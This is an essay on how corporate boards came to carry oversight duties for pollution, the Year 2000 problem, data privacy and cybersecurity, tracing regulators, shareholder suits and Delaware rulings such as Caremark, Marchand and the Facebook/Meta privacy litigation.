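New York City's pension funds owned six million Exxon shares and threatened to vote against management at the annual meeting on May 18 unless the company changed its policies. California's state employee fund hinted that it might join them. About a week after meeting the New Yorkers, Exxon agreed to appoint someone with an environmental background to the board and to recommend that the directors set up a committee to review policies on worker safety and the environment. It also said it would consider spending more on research and prevention, on top of the $5.5 billion it had spent since 1970. The Los Angeles Times' *Exxon, at Shareholders’ Urging, Vows New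 Environment Policies* quoted Harrison Goldin, the city comptroller, who called this "a rather extraordinary development for a large American company", but a spokesman for the consumer group Citizen Action called it window dressing.

Shareholders as a whole were less demanding. At the 1990 meeting, none of the six resolutions asking Exxon to do more for the environment got 10% of the vote, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Shareholders Back Exxon Management*. The change to the board came from a few large funds that could embarrass management before a meeting.

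The episode also helps date when board environmental committees became common. Exxon had spent billions on pollution control over 19 years, apparently without a board committee on the subject. Goldin had just won the concession and had reason to exaggerate its importance, but the remark suggests that such committees were still unusual at large companies. In 1990 the magazine *Directors & Boards* gave much of an issue to the environment as an item on "the Chairman's Agenda". Its publisher, Rock, wrote in *Tragedy of the Commons* that many executives still dismissed their own companies' lapses as insignificant and thought cleanup cost too much. Most heavily exposed companies probably had board oversight by the end of the 1990s, but this is a guess from scattered evidence, and a survey could move the date by years in either direction.

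Two federal measures gave boards further reasons to pay attention. One was the 1991 sentencing guidelines, which had influenced the *Caremark* opinion. Their formula for reducing the fines of companies with compliance programmes did not cover environmental crimes. An advisory group drafted separate guidelines for those in 1993, but the Sentencing Commission never adopted them. For pollution, the 1991 guidelines therefore mattered mostly as a general indication of what a well-run company does.

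The other measure was an accounting bulletin that the SEC's staff issued in June 1993. Companies had been reporting cleanup costs after subtracting the insurance money they hoped to collect, and under the bulletin they had to show the two amounts separately. They also had to record a probable cleanup even without a precise figure. If they could estimate only a range of costs, and no amount in the range was a better estimate than the others, they had to record at least the minimum. Audit committees review the accounts every year, so the cost of cleaning up old waste became a regular item for at least some directors.

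### The first suits

Shareholders had sued long before this. Allied Chemical's directors faced a derivative suit in New York over Kepone, probably from 1976 or 1977. The directors asked the judge to dismiss it because the board had decided the suit was not in the company's interests.

According to *The Business Judgment Rule and the Litigation Committee*, companies persuaded federal courts to dismiss derivative suits whenever a committee of supposedly disinterested directors decided in good faith to end them. A court that accepted such a decision did not have to consider what the board should have known about pollution.

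It is debatable whether the Kepone suit counts as the first, because nobody in the 1970s was pleading the modern oversight duty. A stricter reader might start with 2002, when an investor brought a derivative suit accusing people at the coal company Massey Energy of insider trading and mismanaging environmental policies. Crusto mentions that suit in a footnote, but in the article's main text describes corporate law as a shell that does not address environmental protection. The description is striking because Crusto was a former director of environmental policy at Monsanto, writing fifteen years after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

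The date of judicial recognition has a similar problem. In *Caremark*, Allen observed that the federal government increasingly used criminal law to make companies obey outside rules, and he listed environmental rules as the first example. That remark meets the definition in 1996, but he made it in passing in a case about payments to doctors. A ruling on actual pollution did not come until 2017, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided a case about Duke Energy.

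### Duke Energy and Plains All American

In February 2014, a pipe broke beneath a pond at a closed Duke Energy power plant in North Carolina, spilling coal ash into the Dan River. Duke subsidiaries later pleaded guilty to nine misdemeanors under the Clean Water Act and agreed to pay about $102 million. In *City of Birmingham v. Good*, shareholders claimed the directors knew the company was breaking the law over its ash ponds and relied on a friendly state regulator to let it continue.

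The court upheld the dismissal of the suit. Nobody seriously disputed that the oversight duty covered pollution. But the board's own papers weakened the shareholders' case, because they showed that managers had told the directors about the ash problems and what the company was doing to deal with them. The majority did not think that cooperating with a regulator, even one that proved too lenient, amounted to bad faith. Chief Justice Strine dissented because he thought the same facts supported an inference that the board had accepted a strategy of skirting environmental law.

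A Plains All American pipeline ruptured in California in 2015. The cleanup cost $257 million, and fines and criminal convictions followed. Plains described pipeline integrity and maintenance as its main operational emphasis, but according to the complaint, the board's audit committee "never discussed pipeline integrity". In January 2020 the Court of Chancery allowed the claim in *Inter-Marketing Group v. Armstrong* to proceed, citing *Marchand*, decided seven months earlier. The law firm Selendy Gay describes the case in *Caremark 2.0 Lends Shareholders Agency Against Polluters* (2024).

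Both companies had committed environmental crimes, so the crimes do not explain the different results. The Duke directors could show that they had heard about the danger, so the plaintiffs had to prove that they had reacted in bad faith, which is hard when the minutes record some reaction. The Plains plaintiffs could point to the absence of such a record. It is a little perverse that the better-informed board was easier to defend, since it also had the better chance of preventing its spill, but the legal test is whether directors tried.

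The timing may also have mattered, because *Marchand*, in which the court considered gaps in the board's minutes, was decided between the two rulings. But *Marchand* probably would not have changed the outcome of the Duke suit, because Duke's records did discuss coal ash.

### Why practice came first

The SEC and New York's pension funds changed boards in the 1970s and 1980s without having to prove bad faith. The SEC only had to show that a company's reports were incomplete, and it could then negotiate for a designated director or a report to the audit committee. The pension funds did not have to show even that, because they could press for changes as shareholders at a company's meeting after a recent disaster.

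A shareholder suing in a Delaware court needed a legal duty to rely on, and for most of this period that duty was missing or weak. *Caremark* was not decided until 1996, and *Stone* not until 2006. Between the two decisions, Fontana's proposal still rested mainly on the duty of care, and many corporate charters ruled out damages for breaches of that duty.

But surviving claims over pollution did not become common after *Marchand*, so the law's slowness cannot be the whole explanation. Selendy Gay argues that such claims should be common, because pollution often involves a company's central operations, breaks detailed laws and brings large penalties. By its count, American companies have faced $130 billion in environmental penalties since 2000. Yet Plains is the only pollution case among the surviving claims its article describes. The engine maker Cummins agreed in December 2023 to a record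 $1.675 billion penalty for cheating on emissions, but the first shareholder suits were about misleading investors, not about oversight.

Part of the reason is probably that the practice protects directors. Once a board has an environmental committee that meets and keeps minutes, a shareholder can hardly claim that the board made no effort, and has to argue instead, as Duke's did, that the directors knowingly let the company break the law. Shareholders can make the easier claim only against boards that never adopted what others in their industry were doing. If so, the 2020 ruling is better evidence about Plains than about when boards in general took on pollution, and using it to date the change would be wrong by perhaps a quarter of a century.

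## How did the Year 2000 problem become a board matter?

The Year 2000 problem was a fault in the way many computers stored dates. Bank regulators made bank boards responsible for it about two years after most of the computer industry became fully aware of it, much faster than courts or regulators had acted on pollution. The problem stopped being a serious risk in early 2000, apparently before any court had considered whether the oversight duty covered it.

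| Milestone | Date | What happened | Years after 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management concern | About 1995 | Most of the computer industry became fully aware of the fault | 0 |
| Binding law | 1998, for banks | Regulators adopted safety guidelines for insured banks | 3 |
| Board named | 1997 | Regulators told bank boards to oversee repairs | 2 |
| Common practice | Probably 1998, for banks | Boards received quarterly reports; the year is an estimate | About 3 |
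| First suit | None confirmed | Shareholders sued some directors, mostly over disclosure | – |
| Judicial recognition | None known | The risk passed first | – |
| Surviving claim | None known | The risk passed first | – |

### Two missing digits

To save memory, early programmers stored 1965 as 65 and let the computer assume the 19. A computer might therefore read 00 as 1900 instead of 2000, and miscalculate or shut down. In *Y2K in the Courts* (1999), a published hearing of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, Senator Orrin Hatch said that programmers in the 1950s had expected others to replace their code. Later programmers built on it instead and kept the two-digit dates.

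Some computers failed years before 2000. Produce Palace, a Michigan grocer, spent almost $100,000 on a checkout system that crashed when customers used credit cards expiring in 2000 or later. In 1997, after more than 200 service calls, the grocer filed what its co-owner called the world's first Year 2000 lawsuit.

People disagreed about when the industry had learned of the fault, partly because the answer affected who should pay for it. Hatch, who wanted to limit lawsuits, cited a press report that most of the industry was not fully aware until 1995 or later. The magazine *Computerworld* ran 4 articles on the subject from 1982 to 1984, and 786 from 1995 to January 1999. Customers who sued software makers preferred an earlier date, and one complaint in Hancock Rothert & Bunshoft's *Y2K Lawsuit Summaries (continued)* (1999) alleged that the industry had known since the early 1970s. Both accounts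 could be true, since individual programmers may know of a fault long before companies organize to fix it. The management concern milestone requires organized work, so 1995 is the better starting date, though it is approximate and fits computer companies better than their customers.

### What regulators told bank boards

Four federal agencies supervised insured banks and savings institutions and issued joint guidance through a council. The titles of their first three papers on the Year 2000 problem show how their view of it broadened: "Effect of Year 2000 on Computer Systems" (June 1996), "Project Management Awareness" (May 1997) and "Business Risk" (December 1997). The titles are listed in *Year 2000 Standards for Safety and Soundness* (1998), by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The May 1997 paper described five stages of repair, from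 awareness to implementation, and the agencies expected banks to finish their programming changes by the end of 1998.

By December 1997, the regulators worried that many banks still saw Year 2000 as a problem for the computer department and had budgeted too little for it. They addressed their next statement to boards as well as chief executives. The *Interagency Statement on Year 2000 Business Risk*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) sent to the banks it supervised, says the board "must oversee the institution's Year 2000 efforts". Boards had to require status reports from managers at least quarterly, and managers were to notify them immediately if the project missed a critical benchmark. The reports were to compare progress with the plan, give test results, and cover vendors, major borrowers and fallback arrangements.

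Banks that repaired their own software also had to tell their boards how many "mission critical" applications had reached each stage. The regulators used that phrase for software vital to a core business activity, more than two decades before Strine applied it to food safety in *Marchand*.

Boards were to record any material action on the problem in their minutes, and examiners could read the reports. The FDIC planned to inspect every bank it supervised by the end of June 1998. A bank that fell short risked fines, a lower management rating or rejection of some applications to the agency. Bank boards therefore had to create the kind of record that later helped Duke Energy's directors defend themselves.

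The guidelines of October 1998 gave these instructions more legal force. The agencies issued them under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which told them to set management standards for insured institutions. The guidelines took effect on publication, because the agencies thought there was too little time for the usual public comment first. Boards and managers had to:

- take an active part in planning the work and monitoring progress at every stage
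- oversee the work and give it enough money and staff
- consider Year 2000 risk in any merger, alliance or major new system.

The quarterly reports to the board now had to be in writing. Banks had to substantially finish testing their own critical systems by December 31, 1998, and critical systems controlled by outside suppliers by March 31, 1999. They had to complete all testing of critical systems by June 30, 1999.

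Enforcement could move quickly. If a bank missed a standard, the agency could require it to submit a compliance plan, normally within 30 days. If the bank failed to submit an acceptable plan or carry it out, the agency would order it to correct the deficiency. A federal court could enforce that order without a prior administrative hearing, and the agency could impose fines for violating it. The agencies chose guidelines over a regulation because a regulation would have obliged them to demand a plan from every bank that fell short. As the OCC document explains, they wanted to decide case by case. The guidelines did not cover bank holding companies or businesses outside banking.

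### How lawyers used *Caremark*

Lawyers advising other companies turned to *Caremark*, which was less than two years old. Whalen and Anderson (1998), in *Year 2000 Newsletter*, argued that directors needed a reporting system that would alert them to important Year 2000 risks in time, and a sensible way to decide how to respond. Whalen and Anderson thought many companies would need a special program, because the problem was too widespread and technical for regular procedures.

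Whalen and Anderson imagined a company whose pension manager could not execute trades and whose broken data link made it miss a delivery. Its share price fell and shareholders sued. Whalen and Anderson thought the directors would have powerful evidence of good faith despite the losses if the board had set up a high-level committee, ordered a repair plan, audited the company's possible liabilities and consulted experts. Jeffery (1999), in *Directors' Liability for Year 2000 Failures*, told Colorado lawyers that directors had a heightened duty to deal with the problem because a computer failure would now cripple most businesses.

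This advice was sensible but probably overstated the danger of losing such a case. Both articles treated oversight mainly as a matter of care, as Allen had. Under the law as it later developed, shareholders would have had to show bad faith, and outside banking there were few laws about the problem for directors to knowingly ignore. A retailer that lost sales because its cash registers failed would have looked more like Citigroup, which lost money on a business risk, than like AmSouth, which broke the law.

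### Disclosure and protection from suits

Public companies had to tell investors about the Year 2000 problem. The SEC's staff issued guidance in 1997 and revised it in January 1998. The SEC then reviewed disclosures by 1,023 companies and found that only 27% had finished assessing their systems, though 67% said the problem would not be material. A lawyer writing in the same newsletter asked how companies could know that before they had finished checking, and predicted major system failures.

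In August 1998 the SEC issued a formal release on the Year 2000 problem. As with pollution, the SEC was regulating only disclosure. According to FindLaw's *Disclosure of Year 2000 Problems and Securities Liability*, companies generally had to judge how serious the consequences could be without assuming that their repairs would work. They also had to take reasonable steps to check whether important business partners were ready.

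Companies hesitated to share information that could help others with repairs because they feared being sued if their statements about their own readiness proved wrong. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law on October 19, 1998. The act limited companies' liability for disclosures made in good faith, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating The Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*.

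The Y2K Act of July 1999 covered suits filed after January 1, 1999 over Year 2000 computer failures that occurred before 2003. IT World Canada reported that plaintiffs generally had to give the other side written notice and a chance to fix the problem, then wait 90 days before going to court. Their complaints had to detail the damage, the defect and the defendant's state of mind. The Act also restricted class actions. A judge refused to let three hospitals sue on behalf of a wider group because it had at most 81 members and the Act required 100, according to *Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors.

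The Y2K Act largely exempted federal securities claims from its limits on lawsuits, according to FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*, so investors could still sue over misleading statements. An earlier proposal would have capped directors' and officers' liability at the greater of $100,000 or their past year's pay. Neither the disclosure act nor the Y2K Act counts as binding law on the milestone scale, because both protected companies from suits instead of requiring them to fix anything.

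### The suits that never came

In *Executive risks from the year 2000 software date problem*, Jones (1999) estimated that possibly more than half of top corporate executives and officers were at some risk of being sued personally. Jones, who chaired a software measurement company, put the chance of a suit at 55% for executives who failed to act and 5% for those who acted.

Consultants estimated that Year 2000 repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and that litigation would cost two or three dollars for each dollar of repairs. That implied litigation costs of $600 billion to $1.8 trillion, and $1 trillion became the popular figure. Michael Spencer, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told the Senate hearing that no "intellectually honest observer" could support it. Charles Rothfeld, who represented chipmakers and accountants seeking limits on suits, had no great confidence in the figure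 either, but pointed out that 500 law firms had created Year 2000 practices. The new practices were good evidence of what lawyers expected, but not of how many computers would fail.

GAO found 95 cases that raised Year 2000 issues. Plaintiffs filed 53 of them by the end of 1998, 41 in 1999 and one in 2000. In most of the 18 cases that invoked the Y2K Act, customers tried to make suppliers pay for repairs or replacements. Some companies tried to pass the cost to their insurers, and GTE claimed $381 million from its own.

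FindLaw's *Who is Getting Sued and Why?* reports that most of the shareholder suits alleged false or incomplete statements in a prospectus. The NZ Herald mentioned a few American class actions against directors for failing to prevent Year 2000 problems, but did not name them. Those suits would not meet the first-suit milestone, because shareholders in a class action seek money for themselves, not for the company.

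A derivative suit over poor oversight may still have escaped notice. GAO listed most cases only by name, and few courts tracked Year 2000 claims. Shareholders bring many derivative suits in Delaware's courts, but those courts did not answer GAO's request for information, so GAO had to rely on legal databases and lists compiled by lawyers.

Still, few such suits seemed likely unless share prices fell. Peraino (1998), in *Year 2000 Newsletter*, reported that Spencer's firm had filed the first two class actions over the problem but no derivative suits, because it knew of no company whose share price had fallen materially as a result. Customers also had trouble showing harm. Sang (2000), in *Battling over the Bug*, found that plaintiffs had lost every American case decided by then, mostly because they had sued before anything went wrong.

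The Y2K Act may have prevented some suits too. An industry group credited it with avoiding a "legal firestorm", while Senator Patrick Leahy said big companies had mostly used it to delay relief for consumers. But the lack of serious failures better explains why so few suits followed the rollover, although some disputes may have ended privately after a notice. The Act's 90-day wait cannot be the reason, because GAO kept searching for suits until August 2000, by which time anyone who had given notice in January could have sued.

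### How to score a risk that expired

The Year 2000 problem reached the board-named milestone after about two years. It is harder to score for judicial recognition, which it can almost certainly no longer receive. Statisticians call an event that rules out an outcome in this way a competing event, such as a fatal car crash in a study of when cancer returns.

Suppose that courts eventually recognized all four of the other risks, each after more than five years. If the Year 2000 problem were treated as an ordinary censored case, it would leave the count in 2000, five years after its start, and the median delay would be that of the second-fastest of the other four, when half of them had been recognized. If it stayed in the count as permanently unrecognized, the median would be that of the third-fastest, because only then would more than half of all five have been recognized. The second method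 is better for estimating how long a newly noticed risk will take to reach the courts, since some risks never will. Anyone estimating the delay only for risks that do reach the courts should exclude the Year 2000 problem and say so.

### Why so little went wrong

Most systems kept working on January 1, 2000. In *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, Willemssen (2000) credited leadership and partnerships for the limited disruption. Willemssen was testifying for GAO, which had published many reports on the problem and had some reason to see the effort as a success. But the fault was real, as Produce Palace's crashing registers showed, and many companies had spent years repairing their systems beforehand.

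Skeptics answered that countries and small businesses that had prepared much less also had few serious failures. The federal Small Business Administration had warned that 330,000 small businesses were at risk of closing, but no mass closures followed. Some faults were also trivial. When customers sued the telephone maker Nortel, it replied that the alleged defect affected only how the year appeared on "five minor, insignificant reports".

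The most plausible explanation combines both. Repairs probably prevented serious failures in large, interconnected systems, such as banks' systems, while forecasters probably exaggerated the danger to everyone else. We cannot tell from the evidence how much each contributed, because the companies with the most to lose generally did the most repair work.

If the danger was overstated, some of the money spent on repairs was wasted. Jeffery had listed waste of corporate assets among the claims shareholders might bring. But the business judgment rule would have protected directors who overspent on repairs while following expert advice, and bank directors could also have pointed to their regulators' written instructions.

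## How did data privacy become a board duty?

Data privacy here means how a company itself handles personal information, such as how it collects the information and who it allows to see it. Theft by outsiders is a cybersecurity risk. Large American companies were organizing to manage privacy by 1998, but shareholders apparently did not sue directors for failing to oversee it until a scandal at Facebook in 2018. A judge let that claim go ahead in 2023, so the process took 25 years counting from 1998, about half as long as it took for pollution.

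| Milestone | Date | What happened | Years after 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management concern | 1998 | Large companies formed the Online Privacy Alliance | 0 |
| Binding law | 1999, for financial companies | Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act | 1 |
| Board named | 2019 | A federal settlement required a privacy committee on Facebook's board | 21 |
| Common practice | Probably about 2020 | European and Californian laws covered most large consumer companies; the year is an estimate | About 22 |
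| First suit | 2018 at the latest | Shareholders sued Facebook's directors | 20 |
| Judicial recognition | 2019 | A Delaware judge found some evidence that Facebook's board had failed to oversee privacy | 21 |
| Surviving claim | 2023 | A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the claim against Facebook's directors | 25 |

Four of the seven dates come from a single scandal at one company. If newspapers had not exposed it, all four might have been years later.

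### One industry at a time

Europe moved first, with Sweden passing a national data protection law in 1973 and the European Union requiring all its members to have one in 1995. The US Congress legislated for one industry at a time. A 1996 health insurance law, HIPAA, led to federal rules on medical records in 2000. A 1998 law required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required financial companies to explain their privacy practices to customers and let them opt out of some sharing. Gramm-Leach-Bliley is the best choice for the binding law milestone because it covered thousands of companies and imposed duties on them directly.

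Companies organized at about the same time, partly to persuade Congress that it did not need to do more. In 1998 IBM, Microsoft and dozens of others formed the Online Privacy Alliance, whose members promised to post privacy policies on their websites. Since the 1970s, direct marketers had kept lists of people who did not want their mail, so an earlier starting date is defensible, but those lists dealt more with unwanted mail than with the handling of data.

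Privacy officers appeared soon afterward. AllAdvantage, an internet advertising company, appointed one in 1999, and IBM did so in 2000. The medical privacy rules then required hospitals and health insurers to name a privacy officer. These officers were managers, and none of the three statutes made directors responsible for privacy. Bank regulators gave boards duties over the security of customer data, but those rules were mainly about keeping outsiders from accessing it.

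### Turning promises into orders

Outside the regulated industries, a company could mostly use personal data as it liked, as long as it did not lie about doing so. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, treated breaking a privacy policy as deception. It usually settled these cases through a consent order, in which a company accepts binding requirements, generally without admitting wrongdoing. The FTC normally could not fine a company for a first deception unless the company went on to violate the order.

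Google accepted an order in 2011 over Buzz, a social network that had exposed some users' email contacts. The order required Google to run a comprehensive privacy program and submit to outside audits for 20 years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the order. It could easily afford that, and a shareholder would have had trouble persuading anyone that the loss was worth a lawsuit.

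The possible losses became much larger in May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or €20 million if that is more. For Facebook, which took in about $56 billion that year, 4% came to more than $2 billion. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU. It requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer who reports to the highest level of management, but it does not specifically assign privacy to the board.

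California passed its own privacy law in June 2018, which took effect in 2020. The law gave residents the right to learn what data a company has about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. It applied to any business with more than $25 million in annual revenue that handled Californians' data, so it covered most large American consumer companies.

These laws are the main reason for dating common practice to about 2020. By then, nearly every large consumer company faced a privacy law with real penalties, and audit committees commonly review legal risks of that size. Surveys of boards tend to cover privacy and cybersecurity together, so the estimate could be wrong by several years.

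### A personality quiz

Facebook agreed to a consent order in November 2011, and it became final in July 2012. According to Vice Chancellor Slights (2019) in *In re Facebook, Inc. Section 220 Litigation*, the order required Facebook to obtain users' express consent before giving certain information to other companies. Facebook also had to run a privacy program that an independent professional would assess every two years for 20 years, and give a copy of the order to all current and future directors.

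Facebook let outside developers offer apps, which could often collect data about their users' friends as well as the users themselves. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, released a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. By a later count, the quiz gathered data on more than 87 million users, including the friends of those who installed it. Kogan's company sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm.

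*The Guardian* reported the sale in December 2015. Facebook blocked the app and obtained written assurances that everyone involved had destroyed the data, but it did not tell its users. On March 17, 2018, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times* reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data and used it in the 2016 presidential campaign.

The Facebook case counts as a privacy case because the company's own policies had allowed apps to collect data about users' friends, and the consent order covered how it shared data with developers. It is close to a cybersecurity case, though, because Facebook blamed outsiders who it said had found a way around adequate protections, which would make the failure one of security.

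A shareholder filed the first derivative suit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on March 22, five days after the newspaper reports, according to the court's *Stipulation Regarding Briefing Schedule for Facebook’s Motion for Permanent Injunction*. Another shareholder sued in Delaware on April 25. The table gives 2018 as the latest possible date because an earlier privacy suit against another company's directors may exist.

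### The fight over records

Other shareholders wanted Facebook's internal records before they sued. A construction workers' union fund asked for them in April 2018 and received about 1,700 pages, many heavily redacted. It then went to court for more. Under Section 220, the fund needed only "some evidence" of possible wrongdoing, which Slights called the lowest burden of proof in Delaware law.

Slights ruled for the shareholders in May 2019. He found some evidence that the board had failed to oversee Facebook's compliance with the consent order, though he stressed that he was not finding that anyone at the company had done wrong. The table therefore dates judicial recognition to 2019. A stricter test could date it to 2023, when the court ruled on the oversight claim itself.

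By May 2021 Facebook had handed over 33,888 pages of records, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). Some of the shareholders had filed their own derivative suit a year earlier, and the combined complaint that a judge eventually considered dates from November 2021. So about five of the 25 years between management concern and a surviving claim came after the first suit, and the fight over records took up a good part of that time.

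### Why a consent order helps shareholders

General concern about privacy is weak evidence that directors acted in bad faith, just as public signs of trouble in the housing market were weak evidence in *Citigroup*. Facebook's directors, however, had a legal order that listed what the company must do, and under its terms each director was to receive a copy.

Slights wrote that the order imposed an obligation "much like positive law", so he thought breaching it should be classed with lawbreaking rather than business risk. He quoted the line "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" from an earlier opinion by Strine about the coal company Massey.

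The shareholders still needed evidence that the directors knew Facebook was violating the order. Slights pointed to a report by a British parliamentary committee, which concluded that the scandal would not have happened if Facebook had fully complied with the order. There was also some evidence that Facebook sold favored business partners access to users' data without permission, for a substantial fee. *The New York Times* had reported that Facebook's security chief and general counsel told the chairman of the audit committee about Russian interference and possible privacy violations.

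The directors had a reasonable answer. Facebook's audit committee was responsible for monitoring compliance, and the independent assessor had reported three times that the company's privacy controls met or exceeded what the order required. A report from outside experts had helped AmSouth's directors win in *Stone v. Ritter*. Facebook's staff had also acted against 370,000 apps that broke the company's rules in 2017. Slights acknowledged that there was "certainly room to defend the claim", but he did not have to decide who was right at that stage.

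A consent order binds only the company that signs it, so most boards have never received one. Under Slights's reasoning, a board that knowingly let its company violate the GDPR or California's privacy law should face similar claims, because those are positive law too. Shareholders would have difficulty proving what the directors knew, because nobody has to give each director a copy of a statute, and a long privacy code leaves more room for honest mistakes than an order written for one company.

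### A committee for Facebook's board

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The FTC described this as almost 20 times the largest privacy or data security penalty any government had imposed before. Facebook also had to reorganize how it handled privacy "from the corporate board-level down". A new committee of independent directors would oversee privacy, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would have to certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy program complied with the order. The new order took effect in 2020.

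Shareholders had asked for similar changes for years, according to Open MIC's *Regulator Fines Facebook $5 Billion, Forces Board Oversight on Privacy* (2019). Open MIC campaigns on such issues, so it had reason to emphasize those requests. But shareholders had little chance of forcing the changes themselves. Zuckerberg's special class of shares carried a majority of the votes, so a threat to vote against management, which had worked at Exxon, would have been mostly symbolic.

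The milestone for naming the board could arguably be 2012 instead of 2019. Slights read the 2012 order as already requiring the board to carry out and monitor the privacy measures, which would cut the delay from 21 years to 14. The 2019 date is safer because that year's order created a committee of directors for this purpose. The 2012 order required that directors receive a copy, and Facebook apparently chose on its own to have the audit committee monitor compliance.

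### The 2023 ruling and the trial

By the time a judge considered the oversight claims, Facebook had renamed itself Meta. The 412-page complaint accused Zuckerberg, former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and nine other directors of ignoring signs that the company was violating the 2012 order. It also accused Zuckerberg and others of selling shares while they had inside information.

In a telephone ruling on May 10, 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster refused to dismiss the oversight claims. The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports that Laster doubted whether a majority of the board, many of them close to Zuckerberg, would have confronted him over privacy. This doubt excused the shareholders from first asking the board to sue. Laster said the complaint described "recidivist lawbreaking", and he let the insider trading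 claim proceed only against Zuckerberg. News4JAX's *Delaware judge refuses to dismiss Facebook shareholder suit over user data privacy* (2023) notes that Laster had to accept the allegations as true at this stage.

The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' liability, seems closer to the truth in calling Facebook a "one-company dataset" for privacy problems than in concluding that every company now faces the same concerns. Laster emphasized the scale and repetition of the alleged violations, and few companies have a record like that. The ruling establishes that a privacy claim can survive, but it offers little guidance on how a board would fare after a single violation.

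The trial opened on July 16, 2025, before Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, after four attempts at mediation had failed. By then the shareholders had obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned more than two dozen witnesses under oath. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*, Zuckerberg, Sandberg and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel were expected to testify during the planned eight-day trial. The two sides settled on the second morning, before any of the four testified.

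Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) called the Meta case the first oversight case of this kind to reach trial. Yehonatan Shiman, in an article under CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* heading, called it perhaps the first to reach trial against a director of a public company. The case settled without a judgment on whether the directors had breached their duty.

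### What the settlement paid for

The court approved the $190 million settlement in April 2026. The directors' liability insurers were to pay all of it. Because the suit was derivative, the money was to go to Meta, minus whatever the court awarded the shareholders' lawyers. The defendants denied any wrongdoing.

Insurance Journal (2025) calculated that the shareholders recovered about 3% of the at least $7 billion they had sought. In *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (Leonard and Kay), law professor Jill Fisch said she expected the amount to reflect what the parties thought they could prove more closely than usual, because they had already done all the work. If so, the shareholders' lawyers probably doubted that they could prove bad faith, or most of the damages. The amount of insurance available may also have limited the settlement. Directors' policies commonly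 exclude deliberate misconduct once a court has made a final finding of it, which gives both sides a reason to settle before a judge rules.

The $190 million settlement resolved shareholders' claims that the directors had overseen the company poorly and that they had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The second claim concerned a decision the board had made, not a failure of oversight, and the settlement did not divide the money between the two.

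Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025) lists the other terms. Employees could already report suspected violations anonymously, and Meta agreed to mention privacy more explicitly in its whistleblower program. Every quarter, a board committee would receive a summary of the privacy issues employees raised through the company's hotline. Meta would also adopt a code of conduct for directors and remove Zuckerberg's power to decide whether a director had a conflict of interest. Executives would need approval from the chief legal officer or a designee for their prearranged plans to sell shares.

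Only the whistleblower terms deal directly with privacy, and they are modest compared with the FTC's 2019 order, which had already required Meta's board to have a privacy committee. Meta also agreed that the suit had been a significant factor in its appointment of several new independent directors since April 2018. Those appointments may have mattered more, given that Laster doubted whether the old board would stand up to Zuckerberg.

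### The suit against Alphabet

In September 2026 an Oklahoma pension fund for law enforcement officers filed a similar derivative suit in a California federal court against the directors and officers of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes the complaint, which names Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, among the defendants. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* reports a separate derivative suit about the data Alphabet uses to train AI.

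The pension fund alleges that Alphabet's board ignored many warnings, from the early practice of reading users' emails to the sanctions over Buzz and a record penalty over children's data on YouTube. It says that actions by state attorneys general over location tracking and the "Incognito" browsing mode cost the company more than $2 billion, and that French regulators imposed more than €600 million in penalties. The fund calls data privacy mission-critical for Alphabet and alleges that the audit committee and the full board provided only the appearance of oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations.

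The fund's lawyers have some of the same advantages as Facebook's shareholders, including a 2011 FTC consent order and a long list of later penalties. But their description of the audit committee may weaken their case. If the committee's minutes show that it regularly discussed privacy, the fund will face the same difficulty that Duke Energy's shareholders faced over coal ash.

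## How did cybersecurity become a board duty?

American bank regulators made banks' boards responsible for cybersecurity in 2001, and by about 2015 most large companies' boards were dealing with it. In 2021 a Delaware judge wrote that it deserved monitoring by the board. But as of December 2026, no judge is known to have let a shareholder's oversight claim about a hack proceed, even after some of the largest data thefts in history.

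| Milestone | Date | What happened | Years after 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management concern | 1989 at the latest | Large companies formed the European Security Forum | 0 |
| Binding law | 2001, for banks | Regulators set standards for protecting customer information | 12 |
| Board named | 2001, for banks | The same standards made boards approve and oversee security programs | 12 |
| Common practice | About 2015 | A survey found that most large companies' boards were addressing the risk | About 26 |
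| First suit | 2010 at the latest | Shareholders of the retailer TJX sued its directors | 21 |
| Judicial recognition | 2021 | The Marriott opinion called for board-level monitoring | 32 |
| Surviving claim | None known by December 2026 | Judges dismissed the Marriott and SolarWinds claims | At least 37 |

### From the computer room to the bank board

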